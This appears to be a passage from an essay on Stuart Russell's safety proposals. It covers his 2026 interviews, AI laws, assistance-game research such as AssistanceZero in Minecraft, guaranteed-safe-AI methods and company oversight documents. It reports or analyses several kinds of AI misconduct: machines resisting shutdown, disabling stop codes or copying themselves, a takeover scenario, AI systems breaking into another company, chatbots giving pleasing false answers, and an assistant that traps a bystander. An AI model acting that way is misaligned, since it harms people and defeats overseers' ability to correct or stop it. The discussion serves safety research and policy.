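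In October, after OpenAI dropped its planned GPT-6.1 Astra model because of worrying test results, Russell told The Information that it was "about time" (*Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*). InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the interview, adds that he regretted using the word "alignment" in 2014 because it led people to think the only solution was a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable.

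Russell's design does not require that knowledge, so this regret makes most sense to someone who knows the design. InternetUA explains the standard model and King Midas at some length, then goes straight to Russell's demand for state certification. A reader would learn that perfect alignment is impossible and that governments should test the machines, but not that Russell has another way to build them.

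He did explain it to the Estonian broadcaster ERR in November. Developers train chatbots to please users, so the chatbots learn to give the answers people expect, even false ones. He proposed a system that is never completely certain of its goal and, when it lacks knowledge, acts in the interests of all humanity rather than one user. Such a system could treat a user's approval as imperfect evidence of what would help her. But serving all humanity raises the Somalia problem from *Human Compatible* again, in which an owner's robot leaves to help people who need it more.

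In the same interview, Russell again called for locks in computer chips, and for a cryptographic stop code that a dangerous model could not break, disable or remove by copying itself. Like the termination requirement he had proposed to the Senate, the code has to work on a machine that resists being switched off. Even a working code may not be enough if using it would do too much damage. Russell told the Indian audience that a system which had taken over the internet could hold humanity to ransom, since shutting the internet down might cost tens of trillions of dollars and perhaps kill millions of people.

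### What laws and official documents include

The table compares four parts of Russell's argument with what two official documents, two California bills and a UN speech require or recommend. SB 1047 never became law.

| Text | Misspecified objectives | Ability to shut down | Demonstrated safety before release | Objective uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A preliminary note mentions alignment with human intent | A stop button or similar procedure for high-risk systems | An assessment of high-risk systems | No |
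| SB 1047, vetoed | No | Full shutdown | Safety tests, without a regulator's permission to train | No |
| SB 53 | No | No | Published safety plans only | No |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | No recommendation | No recommendation | No recommendation | No recommendation |
| UN Secretary-General's speech, as reported by Common Dreams | No | Only human control of weapons | Cites aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as models | No |

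The EU's AI Act comes closest to Russell's demands. It bans some uses outright, and its human-oversight rule requires companies to design high-risk systems so that a person can interrupt them. "High-risk" mainly means uses such as hiring, policing and running vital infrastructure, so the rule does not cover every powerful chatbot. It also does not address the possibility that a machine might have a reason to interfere with its stop button.

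The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, summarises research for governments, and its contributors make no specific policy recommendations (China Daily). Its row in the table therefore reflects the report's purpose and is not a judgment on Russell's ideas. The red-lines campaign does note that the 2026 edition recognises red lines as an emerging idea in governance.

The speech was António Guterres's opening address to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. The red-lines organisers had hoped the meeting would produce a summary of clear and verifiable red lines. Guterres said that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments hold their makers to account. But his main concern was autonomous weapons, the subject of Russell's first campaign. In a discussion for the Brookings Institution, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026)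 conclude that the UN forum is advancing.

The last column has no positive entry. This may reflect what legislators can do, because an inspector can check whether a stop button works but would struggle to check whether a neural network is uncertain about its goal. A law could still require companies to test whether a system asks before acting when instructions are unclear, but none of these texts does.

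### How much was Russell's doing?

Policies can agree with Russell without having been influenced by him. Factories had emergency stop buttons long before anyone proposed them for AI, and regulators have tested aircraft and medicines for decades. The termination principle in the red-lines call comes from the Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018, and UNESCO's member states called for a ban on AI for mass surveillance and social scoring in 2021.

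Others made the same demands, sometimes with more direct access. Bengio (2024) defended SB 1047 in Fortune as a "light touch" measure, and after the veto Wiener cited support from Bengio and Hinton in his statement for the California Senate. Bengio and Ressa co-chair the scientific panel that advises the UN on AI, according to a UN transcript. Wiener signed the red-lines call, as did Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. Both signed only after Wiener had written SB 1047 and the EU had passed its Act.

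Events probably did more than any argument to change minds in 2026. Russell cited OpenAI's loss of control over AI systems that broke into another company, Hugging Face, and a letter about enormous risks to humanity from more than 1,000 researchers at leading AI companies. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's proposal that September, but Russell was disappointed that Mark Zuckerberg and President Trump did not. Russell had been warning about such machines for over a decade, which made him an obvious person for journalists to interview after the incidents, but this does not show that his warnings persuaded the companies.

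His clearest contribution was organisational. He helped convene the dialogues in which Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines, and his centre helped take the idea to the UN.

### Harms that have already happened

Some campaigners want governments to start with the people AI is already hurting. Before the Paris summit in February 2025, Amnesty International's *AI ACTION SUMMIT MUST MEANINGFULLY CENTER BINDING AND ENFORCEABLE REGULATION* (2025) urged governments not to put corporate interests ahead of people suffering "the sharpest human rights impacts of AI systems today". Amnesty wanted binding rules, as Russell did, and was not criticising him. But ministers have limited time, and a law designed to prevent human extinction can leave out someone who loses a job or a welfare payment because of a faulty program.

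In one of his more dramatic scenarios, Russell told NDTV in November 2026 that machines might "turn off the sun for a few days" and kill everyone within about 72 hours. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who had shared a panel with him in New Delhi, did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years", but thought work on the risks had to start now.

He has also addressed present harms. In February he warned about chatbots that feed users' delusions. He also signed a declaration with The Elders, a group of former world leaders, alongside Kate Crawford and Alondra Nelson, two scholars known for their work on AI's effects on society. The signatories named surveillance, discrimination and data centres' water use, and wanted "AI safety" to cover social, political and economic effects as well. A regulator could act on many of these harms without an estimate of the probability of extinction.

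## Assistance games in research and company practice, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 Russell told the US Senate that assistance games were too undeveloped for governments to require. Researchers had tried them mostly on toy problems with about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid. His group at Berkeley then tested them on a much larger problem.

### Building houses in Minecraft

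Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell and Anca Dragan, used a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that only she can see, and an assistant tries to help. Each of the site's 1,100 locations can hold one of ten kinds of block, counting air. Both players gain a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point whenever either makes a mistake.

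There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, too many to consider one by one, so the assistant estimates the probability of each kind of block at each location, which takes only 11,000 numbers. If it is 70% sure that a location needs a certain block, placing that block is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. Below 50%, placing the block would lose points on average, so the assistant does better to wait and watch. The assistant is a modern neural network, and engineers can directly read the probabilities that express its uncertainty about the goal.

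The researchers first tried a standard trial-and-error method, and the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it stopped guessing. After a lot of tuning, it still built only 7% of the house. One adjustment, rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, risked reintroducing the King Midas problem that the project was meant to solve. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

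The method that worked, AssistanceZero, adapts AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero plans by simulating sequences of moves, which requires the result and value of each move. In an assistance game, these depend on the person's next move and hidden goal. AssistanceZero trains a network to predict both and uses the predictions to plan. It built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks its simulated partner had to place or break from 200 to 158.

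Simulating the partner was also a research problem. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models of how people play. After five minutes, real people had finished 42% of a house. A model that assumed nearly perfect play had finished 96%, while one that only imitated people had finished 17% because its small errors accumulated. A model that combined imitation with planning had finished 44%. This is real progress in answering the old objection that nobody has a good enough model of human behaviour, though placing blocks is a very small part of that behaviour.

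The table compares AssistanceZero with two assistants that resemble commercial products, all three partnered with this last model. One of the two predicts what the person will do next, much like a code-completion program. The other has also learned to imitate a skilled human assistant, which is the first stage of training a chatbot.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the partner placed or broke | Built by the assistant |
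|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses alone and with different assistants, without being told which assistant they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to correction. When it built walls too high and a person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

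This shows that an assistance game can work with an enormous number of goals, if the goals have enough structure for a network to learn. The study has no full RLHF assistant, so it doesn't show that the design beats RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that they left one out because people would struggle to judge single actions, such as moving left instead of up. The imitator was also a weak comparison, since it learned from only nine sessions of human assistance.

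A more serious limitation is that the researchers had blueprints of the houses AssistanceZero trained on, so they could score every block and correct every prediction. No comparable record exists of what a person wants, whether for a holiday or for her whole life. The participants also knew exactly what they were supposed to build, so the study does not address people who are unsure what they want.

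Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how to apply the method to chatbots. Developers would collect descriptions of many tasks, have one language model play a user with a task in mind, and train the assistant to help without seeing the description. Another model would judge at the end whether the assistant had done the task. Since the reward would depend on the whole conversation, the assistant would be rewarded for asking useful clarifying questions. For a coding assistant, developers could use tests that the user can't see, which would give the assistant a reason to fix bugs the user would never notice. This is a sensible plan, but the judge could be wrong too, and an assistant that learns to satisfy a mistaken judge would again be pursuing the wrong objective.

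### A guarantee of 63%

AssistanceZero comes with no proof that its strategy is close to optimal. In July 2026 Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a simpler, repeated game between a person and an assistant. In each round the person learns her preference for that round and acts. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, then responds, and both receive the same reward. They start with no agreed meaning for her actions, so they have to work one out as they play.

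The proof compares the players' total reward with that of the best pair of fixed strategies chosen with hindsight. In the long run, the paper's algorithms earn on average at least 1 − 1/e of that amount, or about 63%. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall from this level after *T* rounds is at most 1/*T*^(1/4), which is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds. If the players agree on a code beforehand, this limit falls to 1/√*T*, or 0.01 after the same number of rounds.

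An example shows why the guarantee is limited to 63%. Suppose a robot has a few buttons and its owner has many wishes. Each action the robot can take would satisfy some of those wishes. The designer must assign one action to each button so that the chosen actions together satisfy as many wishes as possible.

Checking every combination takes too long when there are many buttons and actions. A quick method is to pick the most useful action first, then the one that adds most to it, and so on. With *k* buttons, each pick closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap to the best possible result. After *k* picks, at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the original gap remains. This fraction rises towards 1/e, or about 37%, as *k* grows, so the quick method achieves at least 63% of the best result.

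In 1998 Uriel Feige proved that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard. An efficient method for doing so would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show how to turn any button problem of this kind into an assistance game, so the same limit applies. Their version for learning algorithms also assumes that random choices don't make those problems easy (technically, that RP is not equal to NP). The limit applies to the worst case, and many particular games are much easier, including the one with paperclips and staples, which has an exact solution.

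The theorem is an advance, but it rests on some strong assumptions. The assistant has to observe the true reward after every round, which in practice means knowing how well it served the person. If companies could measure that, they would have much less trouble with RLHF. The person also has to follow a particular learning algorithm. Her preferences can change from round to round, but not in response to what the players have done. This excludes an assistant that changes what its owner wants, which is one of Russell's main worries. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if an opponent could choose her preferences in response to earlier rounds, the shortfall might never shrink.

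The guarantee also differs from the one Russell first had in mind, that a person is better off with the robot than without it. If the best pair of strategies earns 0.9 a round and the person could earn 0.6 alone, the theorem guarantees her only about 0.57.

### Reading more into a block

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a fix for the robot that builds the wrong block shape whatever its owner does. The first of the two possible shapes needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

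Suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that she wants the second shape, and she places a block at the side. Someone who wanted the first shape would always do that, and someone who wanted the second would do it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first shape rises from 20% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. The second shape is still more likely, so the robot builds it. If she places a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the second shape.

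The new method adds a step to the robot's reasoning. Someone who wanted the second shape, and knew how the robot interprets blocks, would place her block on top, because that removes all doubt. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean the first shape. It now builds whichever shape she wants, however strongly it expected the other, provided it gave both some probability.

The signal does not lower her payoff, because a person who wants the second shape can start with either block. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result in any game where every goal has its own signal and no signal lowers the person's payoff. The proof does not cover the game with paperclips and staples, where a person with nearly equal preferences gave up two cents to make them clear. It also does not cover Minecraft, where a player has about 20,000 actions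 and, with one action per goal, can signal at most about 20,000 goals in one step.

The new robot also depends on her knowing the code. Suppose she doesn't think about the robot and wants the second shape 80% of the time, as it expects. The old robot always builds the second shape, so it is right 80% of the time. The new one misreads her when she wants the second shape but starts at the side, which happens 40% of the time, so it is right only 60% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the new robot at least gives her control over the outcome. That is a good argument if she can learn the code. A robot that responds to its owner is also easier to correct than one that guesses well. But "corrigible" here means she can steer the robot towards any goal it has considered. The method doesn't address a robot with a faulty model of human preferences, or one that could disable its off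 switch.

### Bystanders and learners

These results all involve one person and one machine. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander whom the assistant is not meant to help. They generated small grids with walls and movable boxes, where the user and the bystander each try to reach their own goals. They measured how much the bystander's choices over the next three steps affected what happened to her, and compared this with her influence when the assistant acted at random.

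The table gives the share of grids in which the trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence. One version of the assistant tried to maximize the user's influence. The other inferred the user's goal and helped the user pursue it, which is closer to what the machine does in an assistance game.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's influence | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
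| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one grid, the assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The assistant that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever she moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated her movements as noise that interfered with the user's progress.

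The grids are five by five, and even a small loss of influence counts. The assistants didn't solve a full assistance game. But the result is a simple version of Russell's story about Harriet's loyal robot, which made Ivan late for a meeting, and it occurred without a superintelligent machine. In a preliminary test of 110 grids, Yang and colleagues had the assistant weigh both people's influence equally. This helped the bystander in about half of the grids where she had previously lost influence, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user did significantly worse, which gives a customer a reason to prefer the version that serves only the user.

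An assistant can harm the person it serves by helping too much. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a coach for drone racing that sometimes lets learners crash. After 40 minutes, its learners had cut their lap times by 28% on average, compared with 11% and 6% for two other coaching methods. Wang and colleagues argue that assistance games don't fit coaching because both players in an assistance game must have the same reward. The learner is trying to fly well now, with help, but the coach's goal is for her to fly well later without it.

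Russell could answer that his idea of preferences includes the distant future. If a person flying a drone wants to become a good pilot, her true reward includes her later skill, so a machine that serves it should sometimes let her fly without help. This works in principle, but the designer has to build that long-term goal into the model. A simpler model that included only lap times would produce an assistant that flies the drone for her.

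### Whether there is a utility function to find

Spizzirri objects to the assumption that a person has a utility function for the machine to learn. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. If Berlin is right, some conflicts between values can't be ranked this way, and more observation won't help because there is no correct weighting to discover.

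Engineers usually reply that a machine can keep several objectives separate and discard only the options that are worse on all of them. Spizzirri answers that the machine still has to choose among the remaining options. It can weight the objectives after all, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which he says doesn't scale.

This is a good objection to the claim that a machine could one day know exactly what people want, but it is less damaging to the practice of asking them. Suppose option A scores 8 for liberty and 5 for safety, B scores 6 and 4, and C scores 5 and 9. A scores higher than B on both, so the machine can reject B without asking. The choice between A and C depends on whether liberty gets more than four-sevenths of the weight, so the machine should ask. It needs to ask only about conflicts that matter enough to justify the interruption.

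But the machine would be wrong to assume that her answer reveals weights she had all along. She might decide differently tomorrow without being mistaken on either day. Proofs about assistance games compare rewards under a true *θ*. Without one, they can at most show that she is better off under every reasonable weighting, and even that will often be impossible.

### Proofs without assistance games

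*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Russell, Steve Omohundro and others, describes another family of methods for making AI provably safe. Each method has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

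This approach fits the regulatory barrier that Russell wants, since a developer could present the proof before releasing a system. The system doesn't need to be uncertain about what people want, because people can write the specification themselves. A red line such as "never copies itself" is much easier to write than a complete account of human preferences. But a specification that leaves something out has the same weakness as any other fixed objective.

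The usual objection is that nobody can model the real world well enough. A proof that a system won't help to cause a pandemic would need a model that covers laboratories, cells and the people who might follow the system's advice. Suppose a proof limits the risk to one in 10 million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The proof then supports an overall limit of only about 1%, however carefully the verifier checked it.

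Supporters can reply that a model need not be complete. It can allow for a wide range of possibilities, and the proof then has to hold for all of them. This is promising for a system that controls a power grid or writes software to a precise specification, because engineers already have good models of those, but much less so for a general assistant that talks to millions of people.

### What company documents ask for

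A company could apply Russell's idea by building a system that holds an explicit probability distribution over what its user wants, as AssistanceZero does, or by training an ordinary language model to behave as though it had one. Public documents from three leading companies describe a good deal of the second approach but no plans for the first.

Anthropic published a long constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under the constitution, Claude should work out what people want beyond the literal request, without assuming too much, and ask when a request is truly ambiguous. It should also not undermine legitimate human efforts to correct it, retrain it or shut it down, though it may object openly.

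Anthropic's reason for wanting Claude to accept oversight sounds like Russell's. Training is imperfect, so a model might have bad values without knowing it. But in the off-switch game the machine defers because it is uncertain what people want, while Anthropic wants Claude to accept oversight whether or not it finds the argument for doing so convincing. That is closer to what Ryan Carey recommended in 2017, when he showed how a machine with a faulty model of human preferences could ignore its off switch. The precaution is sensible as long as the training works. However, Claude's disposition to accept oversight is part of the same network whose values may be faulty, unlike the shutdown module in Carey's proposal, which is separate.

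OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks instructions by who gives them. It also tells models to consider the user's underlying goal, and to ask about an unclear request when a wrong guess would do more harm than the interruption. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning. The 2025 version of the Model Spec forbids models from adopting goals of their own, such as self-preservation or avoiding shutdown. The document gives models rules for handling uncertainty but doesn't specify how a neural network should represent that uncertainty.

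Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah, Alex Irpan, Alexander Matt Turner and colleagues, proposes using AI to help people judge the work of more capable AI, and training models on those judgments. Other systems would monitor the models and limit what they can access, in case the training fails. None of this requires a model to keep a probability distribution over possible human goals.

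These documents describe what companies intend, and a model may not always comply. They also don't rule out unpublished research on assistance games. A model that asks good questions may well have something that works like uncertainty about its user's goals. But engineers can't look it up the way they can the probability that a Minecraft wall needs another block, and no theorem guarantees that it will lead the model to accept being switched off.

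Ignorance of Russell's work is an unlikely explanation, at least at Google DeepMind. Dragan, who helped invent the assistance game and worked on AssistanceZero, joined the company to lead its work on AI safety and alignment, and co-wrote the 2025 plan. Turner, another co-author, had been a postdoctoral researcher at Russell's centre. Shah, the first author, wrote his doctoral thesis at Berkeley and had argued for assistance games over reward learning. Pieter Abbeel, another inventor of the assistance game, joined Amazon in 2024 with colleagues from his robotics company to work on AI models for robots. Dylan Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT, leaving Russell as the only one of the four inventors still full-time at Berkeley.
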